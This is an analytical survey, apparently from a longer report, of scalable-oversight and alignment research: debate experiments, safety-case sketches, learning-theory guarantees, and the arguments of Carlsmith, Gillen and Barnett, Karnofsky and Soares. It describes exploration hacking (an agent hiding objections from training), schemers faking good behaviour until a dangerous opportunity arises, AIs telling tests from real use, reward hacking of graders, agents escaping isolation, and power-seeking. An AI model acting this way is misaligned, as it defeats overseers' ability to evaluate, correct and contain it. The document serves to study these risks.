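The best-known early experiments used a passage of text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the passage was hidden, while Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none when a weak judge could see all the information. Some of the benefit may therefore have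 come from quoting the passage to a judge who hadn't read it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the comparison also favoured debate because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. Their judges could see the whole problem, and the system that proposed a solution defended its own work. A critic then chose whether to agree. They tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. Adding the critic improved a score that weighs both kinds of error by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections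 instead of accepting them on trust. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the gains came almost entirely from one good critique, not from the repeated narrowing on which the theorems depend.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with the wrong general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. When groups of people combined their verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

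AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, judges in the minority switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Irving and colleagues' central claim would lead one to hope for the opposite.

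A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time, whichever side is true, has a likelihood ratio of about 1.36. Even if such verdicts were independent, reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take about fifteen of them.

It is also unclear whether the systems need to argue. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports on a format in which two systems work through their disagreement together. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for two stronger ones. The result for the weakest judge is more relevant because people will be weak judges of a system above the capability threshold.

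Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent, and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time. They then calculated the chance of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each would have only a 59% chance overall.

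| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, so debate's advantage over the others is less impressive than it looks. The trend behind the figure is more encouraging, because on one set of questions more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Improving the judge might therefore help. However, all the figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and the models played dishonest roles because they were instructed to.

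The proposal requires developers to train a model to win debates, and none of this shows what happens when they do. Carro and colleagues describe two early attempts from 2026. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. In the other, training against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

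### A safety case claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a system much like the laboratory's research agent. The system in the sketch is slightly superhuman. It works in an offline datacentre for, say, twelve hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. Debate trains it to give correct answers, and the training continues during use. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. It rests on four claims, which are supported in very different ways.

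| Claim | Proved | Open to measurement | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has found nearly the best strategies for the debate | An estimator can keep up with the prover without far more computing | Whether scores have levelled off | Training can find these strategies, and the agent is not holding back |
| Such strategies give mostly correct answers | True for stable arguments if the final human judgements are right | How often judges err where the answer is known | Judges have no serious blind spots elsewhere, and the arguments that matter are stable |
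| The error rate stays low in use | Total losses stay limited if the training signal is right and single mistakes are cheap | Whether retraining happens often enough | Behaviour does not change much between updates |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Nothing | How well the datacentre resists attack | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs cannot coordinate |

The first claim is most vulnerable to "exploration hacking", in which an agent avoids trying strategies that it does not want training to reinforce. For example, it might know a good objection to its own work but never raise it, so training would never reward the objection. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and know of no robust way to close it. One of their ideas is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice had been winning only because Bob held back, her score should then fall. This test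 is promising, but Bob usually starts as a copy of the same model as Alice, and he might keep holding back.

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a debate that explores every argument, with a person judging every branch. They argue that real debates would reach the same conclusions, and that these would mostly be true. The prover-estimator theorem supports the first step for stable arguments, but Buhl and colleagues give no evidence of stability. The second step depends largely on the judges. Random mistakes average out over many debates, so even a judge who is right 57.6% of the time could provide a usable training signal. But if the judge is usually wrong about one kind of question, training rewards the wrong answer to it, and more training makes the agent more reliably wrong. As with the panel, developers can measure these systematic mistakes only where they know the answers.

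The third claim is mostly a matter of engineering, as long as no single mistake is a disaster, which the fourth claim is supposed to guarantee. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotaging a piece of research takes ten bad actions. If bad actions happened independently, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent that behaved perfectly for nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues reduce this danger by putting every action and the final paper through debate, which helps only against errors that debate can catch. They also need the runs to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had got around both kinds of isolation.

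Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch than to most, because the sketch has so far mainly been used to identify research that developers would need before building such a system.

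### What debate needs in place of a theory of agency

The bound on a dishonest prover's reward holds for every strategy available to a system with a given amount of computing, regardless of what goals the system has, or whether it has any. In this respect the theorem resembles the engineers' proof that a device leaks no information. Outer alignment requires that winning debates and giving correct answers coincide under this objective. For factual questions with stable arguments and sound judges, the theorem would be a reason to expect this without relying on a theory of agency.

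Barnes and Christiano explain why correct answers might be enough to get good outcomes. If a model recommends a plan because of its consequences and describes those consequences, people can reject a plan they would dislike. They could do this without defining their values beforehand, as long as they could recognise a bad consequence from the model's description and the model reported all the relevant information it had, including what it could not defend step by step.

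The remaining assumptions are about people, arguments and training. Researchers can study how people judge arguments without knowing anything about an AI's goals. Exploration hacking is harder to separate from a theory of agency, because an agent does it to protect its goals. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid the question of goals by showing only that the agent has not passed up much reward. That may be easier than defining deception, but it still requires predicting what a trained system could have done and didn't.

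Even if researchers established all this, the sketch would cover only one of the two abilities that define the capability threshold, the ability to help solve alignment. A contained system might do that work while each of its mistakes did little harm. The other ability is disabling the world's AI hardware from where the system is running. A system could do that with very few bad actions, so a low average error rate would offer little protection. Buhl and colleagues have suggested debating candidate actions before the system takes any of them, but they say this would only partly solve the problem.

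The laboratory could start with a more modest test, hiding known flaws in research proposals and measuring how often trained debaters lead its panel to them. If the panel missed many of the flaws, debate would not be ready. A good result would be evidence only about flaws that somebody at the laboratory already understood.

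## Guarantees from learning theory and a science of generalisation

A panel that catches planted flaws may still miss others, and an agent that behaves well in situations its developers anticipated may behave differently elsewhere. Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies when success on a sample provably extends to new cases. If researchers could use it to show that an AI system that does what people want on a sample will also do so in new cases, developers could have grounds for confidence without a theory of agency.

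### Many requirements instead of one objective

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes treating alignment as a question of this kind. It builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner sees random examples and must find a rule that will probably do nearly as well as possible on new ones. The guarantee holds only if error is measured the same way as in training and the new examples come from the same source. A cow detector trained on pictures of grassy fields can meet this guarantee and still miss a cow standing on sand.

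The measure of error can also be wrong. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car to predict what human drivers do. On a wide road, a model lowers its average error a little by predicting exactly how far left or right a person would steer. A 50% chance of hitting a rare obstacle adds little to that average, because such obstacles seldom appear. One model can therefore imitate people better than another by this measure and be far more dangerous.

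Engineers deal with this by writing separate requirements. In Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, which scores errors, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. A requirement about hazards could count collisions in dangerous scenes only. The developers' intention is a probability distribution T over all such requirements, and the aim is to find a system h with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn from T:

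P₍ℓ,D,τ₎∼T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ]

A system gains nothing by doing better than a threshold requires, so accurate imitation cannot make up for collisions. T also determines how much hazards count, however rare they are on the road.

The laboratory might require its research agent to disclose gaps in its proposals, report failed experiments and refuse to edit its own test results. It would train the agent on some requirements and hold others back, then test whether an agent that meets the training requirements also meets those it has never seen.

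### What the theorems guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the "mis-alignment gap" as the average squared violation over all requirements in T, minus the average over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the violations in training are small too. To estimate the gap to within ε, developers need a number of fresh requirements proportional to 1/ε². A simple method needs about 1/ε³ examples in total, while a more elaborate one needs about 1/ε². In the worst case, no method can improve on 1/ε² by more than a constant factor, so halving the error takes four times as many requirements.

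Another theorem gives a pass-or-fail certificate. Developers draw n requirements at random, test the system on k fresh examples of each, and accept it only if it passes every one. If the system violates more than a fraction ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, they will accept it with probability at most δ, provided that

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²)

For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this means 1,382 requirements with 35 examples each, or about 48,000 examples. If an acceptable system would pass at least half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 500. The theorem does not guarantee that acceptable systems will pass, since one whose loss is right at a threshold can easily fail by chance.

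These results hold for any system, whatever its goals and however developers trained it. But developers must settle on the system before they draw the requirements. If they use the results to improve it or to choose between systems, they need fresh requirements to check the improved or chosen system.

### Training on many requirements

The paper's training method, proxy-boosting, repeatedly shifts weight towards requirements that the latest model handles poorly. All n training requirements start with equal weight. In each round, developers train a model to minimise the weighted average loss, then test it on fresh examples of every requirement. They multiply each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where v is the measured loss minus the threshold and η sets the size of the adjustment, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. After B rounds, the finished system picks one of the B models at random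 for each task.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Some single model must be able to meet almost every requirement with a margin γ to spare, and the training in each round must come within some amount ξ, smaller than γ, of the best possible weighted loss. With ρ = γ − ξ, the system meets all the training requirements with probability at least 1 − δ if

B ≥ 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

For 1,000 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 44,000 rounds, each producing a model. This is the worst case, and fewer rounds might be enough in practice. The guarantee applies only to the average over all the models, which is a more serious limitation. If one model in 44,000 would try to seize the laboratory's computers, the system could still meet every requirement, and the laboratory would run that model about once in every 44,000 tasks.

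### Two open problems

Proxy-boosting ensures success only on the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many of these a learner needs before its success extends to unseen ones. There is an elementary answer if training can produce only M different models and developers can measure each model's losses exactly. With probability 1 − δ, every model's rate of violations in training is within ε of its rate over all requirements if

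n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. For ε = 0.01, the formula then gives about 55 trillion requirements. Real networks generalise from much less data than such formulas specify, but existing theory does not explain why, even for ordinary learning.

The other open problem is how to choose T, since every guarantee is relative to it. T can contain thousands of near-copies of one requirement and still leave important parts of a task uncovered. The paper suggests having an AI agent write requirements and look for missing ones by studying how systems fail, but warns that the agent may share blind spots with the system it is testing. The laboratory has the same difficulty with its panel. If nobody knows that a kind of flaw exists, T will probably contain no requirement about it.

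### The sampling bound

A simpler guarantee shows how much depends on where the test cases come from. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and developers observe a proportion p̂ in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, developers set the right side to 0.001 and ε to 0.01. They need n = ln(2,000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 trials. This number doesn't depend on the network's size or goals.

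An error of 0.01 is far too large for a system above the capability threshold. Developers can get a tighter bound if they see no failures, because n clean trials show with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability p is below about 6.9/n. Suppose a system will take a million actions, any of which could be catastrophic, and the developers want the total risk to be below 1%. They need p to be below one in 100 million, which takes about 690 million clean trials. Automated testing might be able to run that many, but the trials must also come from the distribution the system will meet in use.

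### When a system can tell a test from real use

If a system can always tell tests from real use, then for any well-behaved model there is another that behaves the same in every test but differently in real use. No number of tests can distinguish the two models, even though the second could fail in anywhere from none to all of the real cases. This could happen without deception if the second model learned a rule that worked in the tests because of some feature they shared, as the cow detector did with grass.

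Part of the guarantee survives if tests and real cases are hard to tell apart. Let d be the largest difference between the probability of any event in a test and its probability in real use. Since a failure is one such event,

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + d

Given a single case that is equally likely to come from a test or from real use, the best possible guesser will correctly say which it is with probability (1 + d)/2. If that guesser is right 55% of the time, d is 0.1, so failures can be at most ten percentage points more common in use than in tests. If it is right 99% of the time, d is 0.98 and the bound is almost worthless.

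Small clues add up over a long task. An agent that sees a thousand independent clues, each pointing the right way 55% of the time, and goes with the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Testing whether today's models can spot the difference can give developers a lower bound on d, but it cannot establish that d is small, because a more capable system might notice clues that those models missed.

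### Carlsmith's four steps

Some tests have to differ from real use. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it, for instance by escaping or seizing power. Developers can't test what an AI would do in such a situation without risking the catastrophe they want to prevent. Carlsmith divides the problem into four steps:

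1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs to mislead people about what it would do on dangerous ones.
3. Study how AIs generalise from some safe inputs to others, until there is good reason to expect this AI to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue on those inputs.

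Outer alignment matters in the first and last steps. In the first step, a panel that misjudges proposals could reward the wrong behaviour. Carlsmith expects the last step to be comparatively easy, because most reasonable instructions plainly exclude sabotage or a takeover, and other AIs could help look for gaps in the instructions.

Carlsmith finds the second step the hardest. A schemer, an AI that behaves well as part of a plan to gain power, would try to act just like a safe one. Developers could offer it a fake chance to go rogue, but a clever AI may recognise the fake and wait for a real one. For some opportunities, such as those that would come with great advances in technology, making a convincing fake is much harder than recognising one. Developers might get around this by altering the AI's internal picture of the world directly, or by adding noise to its parameters to expose what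 it is hiding, but he doesn't count on either method. He also warns that if developers train an AI until their detector finds no scheming, they may only teach it to hide its scheming better. That risk is smaller if they use the detector only to check finished models.

Even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, developers still need what he calls a "science of non-adversarial generalization". New opportunities might tempt an AI or show that its refusals were shallow, and new knowledge might change how it understands its instructions. Researchers can safely study milder versions of these changes, and they can test AIs much more thoroughly than psychologists can test people.

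Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do many tasks better by pressing a button for more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but it never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training or testing. They want to know whether it will press the button when it first meets one. They could also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then introduce each group and see whether the AI presses the button. If it never did, they would have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

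The held-out fans serve the same purpose as held-out requirements in Aligned-PAC learning. They are good evidence about Dolphins fans because supporters of different teams don't differ in any relevant way, so the developers might as well have picked the teams at random. Theeparation between safe and dangerous inputs is not random, because the developers sorted inputs by whether the AI could successfully go rogue. They studied only inputs where it could not, and the possibility that it could is what worries them most. Dangerous inputs would therefore not be typical of the studied ones, however many safe inputs the AI handled well.

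Carlsmith acknowledges this limit. He is not sure there is any principled way around it and thinks some uncertainty may always remain. Developers could at least avoid making an AI more capable at the same time as giving it dangerous options. It is easier to predict whether a kind and honest person would rob you given the chance than to predict what they would do after also taking an unfamiliar drug that made them more intelligent.

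### Alien motives

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. In their view, the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI would take over and create it.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks AIs may well have alien motives of this kind. He also accepts that these motives would be disastrous in an AI free to shape the whole future by its own values. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. An AI can refuse an action because of the kind of action it is, such as a lie, regardless of which distant outcome the AI would most prefer.

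Carlsmith imagines two AIs that refuse to lie. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI is safe as long as the two concepts also agree, or differ only harmlessly, on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. Two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. Image classifiers likewise make mistakes that no person would make, yet they recognise most new pictures of cats. Carlsmith says nobody has shown that obedience is fragile in the way values are supposed to be, meaning that a slightly different motive would probably lead to a catastrophe.

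Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to prevent this. They could make AIs more capable only in settings where the AIs have no way to go rogue, then test and train them further before giving them real work. They might also keep training an AI on its real work, with people checking a small random sample of episodes. The AI could not tell which episodes people would check, so d would be zero and the sampling bound would apply.

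Random checking works well for mistakes that people can recover from, but it can't rule out a single catastrophic failure, such as the AI disabling the world's AI hardware. If reviewers checked a random 1% of episodes, they would have read 38,000 by the time the AI had finished 3.8 million. If they found no failures, they could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the 3.8 million episodes contained at most about 690.

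The best answer to Carlsmith is that an agent searches for ways around its own restrictions. People don't usually choose cat pictures to fool a classifier, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task will produce many plans and keep those that seem effective and permitted. If it even rarely misjudges what is forbidden, a wide enough search will probably find one of those errors, just as choosing from a million rated plans turned up the disastrous ones. One critic, commenting on the essay, argues that researchers should therefore ask what a very capable AI is optimising for, rather than how its behaviour generalises. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well while people could control it, and it would be unsurprising if it escaped once they couldn't.

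Carlsmith counts this among the biggest obstacles to building obedient AIs, and agrees that it gets worse as an AI has more ways to take power. He replies that developers can close off many of those ways by restricting what the AI can access. He also suggests that if an AI pursues a task only because it was told to, a distorted idea of instructions might weaken its pursuit of the task as well as its restraint, leaving it useless rather than dangerous.

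The first reply suits the moderately capable AIs that Carlsmith mainly has in mind. It is weakest at the capability threshold, where a system probably has several ways to take power. The second depends on the AI having no separate drive to finish tasks, but training could easily create one by rewarding finished work. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, usually broke its promise when it believed its grader rewarded finishing. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien AIs smarter than people, and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

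### Experiments that would count as evidence

Another reply to the book, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, points out that models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in other languages and in programming. This is evidence that instruction-following generalises, and it makes Carlsmith's hopes more plausible. But a new language gives a model no new way to take power. The post also suggests dividing the leap to much more capable AI into many small steps. One commenter objects that some alignment may be lost at each step, so the risks would compound as they do in nested oversight.

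In a more informative experiment, researchers could train several agents without ever giving them the chance to change their own permissions, then give them that chance in a sealed simulation. The agents should have different training histories but equally good test scores. Before running the simulation, the researchers would write down how often they expected each agent to abuse the opportunity. If they predicted only that every agent would behave well, and every agent did, the result would support simple optimism just as much as their theory. Correctly picking the worse agent in each of twenty independent pairs would be stronger evidence, because guessing would succeed only about one time in a million.

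Researchers would also need to predict which agents would become confused or give up, and which would try to gain control. Carlsmith's argument allows for AIs that behave oddly in new situations, provided that they don't seek power. An experiment that counted every departure from instructions as the same kind of failure could not test this.

Other researchers should secretly train some of the agents to behave well only when they recognise a test. If the first group couldn't identify these agents, it would have no grounds for trusting the rest. The method should also work beyond the range in which researchers developed it. They could fit it to weaker models and small changes of situation, then predict the results for a stronger model and a larger change. An unexpected kind of failure in the stronger model would be a reason not to extrapolate further.

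To test the objection about search, researchers could give an agent a rule that hinders its task and vary how long it can search for a plan. If Carlsmith's analogy with image classifiers holds, violations should stay rare as the search gets longer, whereas his critics would expect them to become more common. The researchers would have to predict how fast violations increase and when the agent first finds a previously unnoticed loophole.

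## Using AI to solve alignment or to disable the world's AI hardware

Solving the alignment problem and disabling the world's AI hardware are the two abilities that define the capability threshold. If a system could do either without pursuing outcomes, it would have no reason to search for ways around its restrictions, and developers would need to know much less about its goals.

### Whether new research requires goals

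Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett think such a system is unlikely. Their paper, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, concerns research that would take many people several years, such as curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They include alignment research in this category, and by useful help they mean an AI that makes that research thirty times faster.

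1. People can describe such a project only by its result, because nobody knows the steps beforehand.
2. The obstacles will be new and varied, so nobody can supply a response to each one in advance.
3. A system that succeeds anyway must work out its responses as it goes, which means it can tell which actions lead to the result.
4. It must also decide for itself what to learn, and what it learns will take it further from the conditions of its training.
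5. Training adjusts a system according to its behaviour, and many different goals produce the same behaviour in training.
6. The system will therefore probably pursue a goal that nobody intended, in situations where the difference matters.

The Manhattan Project illustrates the fourth step. Its scientists needed to estimate difficult quantities, so they invented Monte Carlo methods, which do this by random sampling. They could not have learned these methods in earlier training because the methods did not exist yet.

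For the fifth step, Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI that solves puzzles and loses reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. It might learn not to want to hack the checker, or it might learn the false belief that hacking never works and start hacking once it finds out otherwise. Another AI, trained to make money legally, might end up wanting money and having a separate reflex against anything that looks like theft. That reflex would not stop it from paying someone else to break the law.

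They describe this as mainly a failure of inner alignment, since it could happen even if people knew exactly what to tell the AI. But the first three steps also matter for outer alignment. If people can describe only the result, the objective has to score outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues found such objectives hard to specify safely. Adding prohibitions is of limited help. A ban on false statements still lets a system mislead people with true ones, and a ban on manipulation needs some account of what people end up believing, which is another outcome.

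The first three steps seem much stronger than the last. An unintended goal isn't necessarily disastrous, as Carlsmith's example of "schmonesty" showed, and counting the goals that fit the training data doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce.

Gillen used to think that language models were safe because they only imitated the people who wrote their training text, and that the danger came from reinforcement learning. On that view, a laboratory could build a superhuman assistant by lightly fine-tuning a language model. He now thinks he was generalising from models that were too weak to do research. Anything that can do new research must choose actions based on their consequences, so once we assume a system has that ability, we learn little about whether it is goal-directed from how much reinforcement learning it had.

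One critic replied that research might require only the ability to work towards whatever goal the context supplies, not a goal that persists across contexts. Gillen partly agreed but thought this state unstable, arguing that someone who stopped caring about money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. A system that remembers earlier contexts could plausibly do the same, so a laboratory might prevent this by resetting the system after each piece of work. Gillen and Barnett object that an assistant reset after every four hours' worth of work would spend each session catching up.

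Research agents have since got around this difficulty. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the agent began each attempt in a fresh session and read a file of what it had already tried. An agent with such a file can follow a plan for days, so it is no longer really a four-hour assistant. But it has to carry the plan between sessions in a file that people can read.

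Gillen and Barnett's list of hard projects includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and an unreleased version of Claude has now proved the Riemann hypothesis. Systems built by roughly current methods can therefore do at least one kind of work on the list. The lack of a catastrophe since then is only weak evidence against the last step of their argument, because a system with the wrong goals and no good opportunity to act on them would also have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

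### Karnofsky's discussion with Soares

Perhaps an AI system could be excellent at research and unremarkable at everything else. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, defended this possibility in messages with Nate Soares in late 2022. Soares reviewed Karnofsky's summary of the exchange, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, pursues things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and does not reliably avoid what Karnofsky called "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions". They also agreed that rewarding AIs for ever more ambitious results would probably produce such a system. It would learn to avoid the dangerous actions its overseers could catch.

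To find out where they differed, Karnofsky proposed a training method that he considered unusually safe. Developers would make a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, train it to predict text, and then use around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, "Alice". Both men accepted that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

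Soares expected the imitation to fail when Alice reaches the limit of what she knows. Suppose she is studying a neural network one neuron at a time. A model can predict her for a while with shallow rules, such as "after one neuron, she examines another". But when she finishes the last neuron and has to decide what to do next, the model needs more general habits to predict her, such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and asking what the work is for. Human writing is full of examples of these habits, which are useful whatever one's goal is.

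Alice's decency is harder to learn from the same text. She doesn't murder strangers for research money, but a ruthless person with a plan to conquer the world wouldn't either, because it would be a stupid risk. Her good conduct is therefore about as likely if she is ruthless as if she is decent. Soares added that when the model goes beyond its training, mistakes in its problem-solving habits cause failures, so it can notice and correct them, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about decency.

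Soares was about 85% confident that the method would produce a dangerous system if it produced a useful one. He said this confidence came from playing both sides of an imagined game. One player describes a way the trained system could go wrong, the other looks for a training example that would have prevented it, and they keep taking turns. Karnofsky found this hard to weigh, which is reasonable because nobody else can inspect Soares's imagined game.

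Karnofsky had two doubts. He thought avoiding egregious acts was a much lower bar than having good values, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to achieve it. He also thought a system could do very good alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and seldom questioning its own purposes. He suspected the second doubt mattered more. If he came to share Soares's view of research, he would find it much less plausible that the system would stay safe.

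A researcher commenting on the discussion gave an example of the kind of thinking Soares had in mind. The commenter had spent weeks trying to prove something that turned out to be false, and then had to ask why the result had seemed worth having and what else might serve the same purpose. An AI told to make itself corrigible might discover that corrigibility as stated was impossible, ask the same questions, and settle on a loophole. But the commenter thought Soares overrated this step, and that researchers spend most of their effort finding useful partial models among a vast number of possible ones.

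Karnofsky also proposed observations that should change Soares's mind or his own. Soares should reconsider if AIs trained by familiar methods did really useful alignment research while remaining silly in important ways, and everyone was still alive. Karnofsky would reconsider if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* and still produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares doubted that they would agree on which alignment research counted.

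By late 2026, AI systems had done mathematics at the highest level, while their published alignment research consisted mostly of raising scores on tests. This looks a little more like the situation in which Karnofsky said he would reconsider. But the gap can also be explained without dangerous habits of thought, since developers can score a proof and train on the result but have no comparable score for an idea about alignment.

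### The hardware task as an instruction

Disabling the world's AI hardware while others resist more clearly requires goal-directed behaviour than doing alignment research does. As Gillen and Barnett point out, opponents look for the strategies that a system has least experience with, so the system can't rely on rehearsed responses.

Disabling hardware also looks easier to specify than "solve alignment", because the result is physical and someone could in principle count the chips that still work. But suppose developers told a system to "disable the world's AI hardware, then stop" and scored it by that count.

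| Part of the instruction | What it leaves open | What a count of working chips would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "AI hardware" | Whether it covers chips used for games, weather forecasts and medical scans, or ordinary processors that can run a small model | The loss of services unrelated to AI development |
| "the world's" | Whether anyone is exempt, and who had the authority to decide | Conflict between governments that blame one another |
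| "disable" | For how long, and whether owners may repair their machines | Permanent loss where a pause would have been enough |
| "then stop" | How certain the system must be that it has finished, and whether it must prevent rebuilding | Lasting control over industry, research or people |

The instruction also doesn't specify how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. If one plan would disable 95% of the chips and hurt nobody, and another would disable 96% but leave hospitals unable to treat patients, the second scores higher. This happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where the robot sacrifices whatever its proxy leaves out.

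It is hard to define "then stop" for a system told to disable the world's AI hardware. Suppose its score is the probability that no working AI chip remains. However long it has searched, it may have missed one, so it can always improve its score by searching further. Developers could tell it to stop at 99%, but many plans would reach 99%, and that threshold wouldn't rule out plans people would find unacceptable. If the chips must stay disabled for ten years, the system also has to prevent anyone from making more, so it would have to supervise humanity for a decade instead of stopping.

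A penalty for changing the world, if large enough to prevent all the unlisted harms at once, would also penalize success. The intended result is itself an enormous change, since it would halt AI development everywhere and ruin some of the world's largest companies. Developers could exempt the intended changes only by listing them, and the penalty was meant to avoid the need for a list. A quantilizer could not help much either, because it needs a trusted record of people doing the task safely, and no such record exists.

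A current language model would fill many of these gaps sensibly. If asked, for example, it would say that hospitals matter. That is a real improvement on the genie who throws someone's mother out of a burning building. But the developers would be relying on the model's judgement about trade-offs that no person has ever faced. They could not check that judgement with a trial run, and they would get the count of chips only after the harm was done.

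### Using AI to align AI

By contrast, people can study an alignment proposal for as long as they like before acting on it, which is one reason AI developers hope to hand much of the research to AI. Another reason is speed. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand over the research once AI improves itself, and Ryan Greenblatt says they fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

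Using AI to solve alignment looks circular, because the laboratory has to trust the AI before it can rely on its answer about how to make AI trustworthy. If only a system above the capability threshold could find that answer, people would need to have solved alignment before they could ask for help with it.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes the AI that helps with alignment research from the superintelligence it would help align. He borrows Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the helper, and if they couldn't, the helper might make it possible.

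Carlsmith's answer shows that the plan need not be circular, but not that anyone can build the helper or recognise one. He accepts that both routes might fail, in which case people should refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to make human researchers more capable. He also expects that an AI able to take control from people could do expert-level alignment research, so there would probably be a period when such research was available and people had not yet lost control. Gillen and Barnett would reply that the helper already needs goals of its own to do the work, and that its developers won't know what those goals are.

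Carlsmith proposes that people keep evaluating the helper's work rather than trust it completely. How well they could do this depends on the kind of research. Sometimes they need only check whether a number went up. In ordinary science they can also test predictions and check the mathematics. But some questions about alignment resemble philosophy or futurism, where people can evaluate an answer only by thinking about it and have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to start with experimental research and use it to improve how people evaluate the rest of the work.

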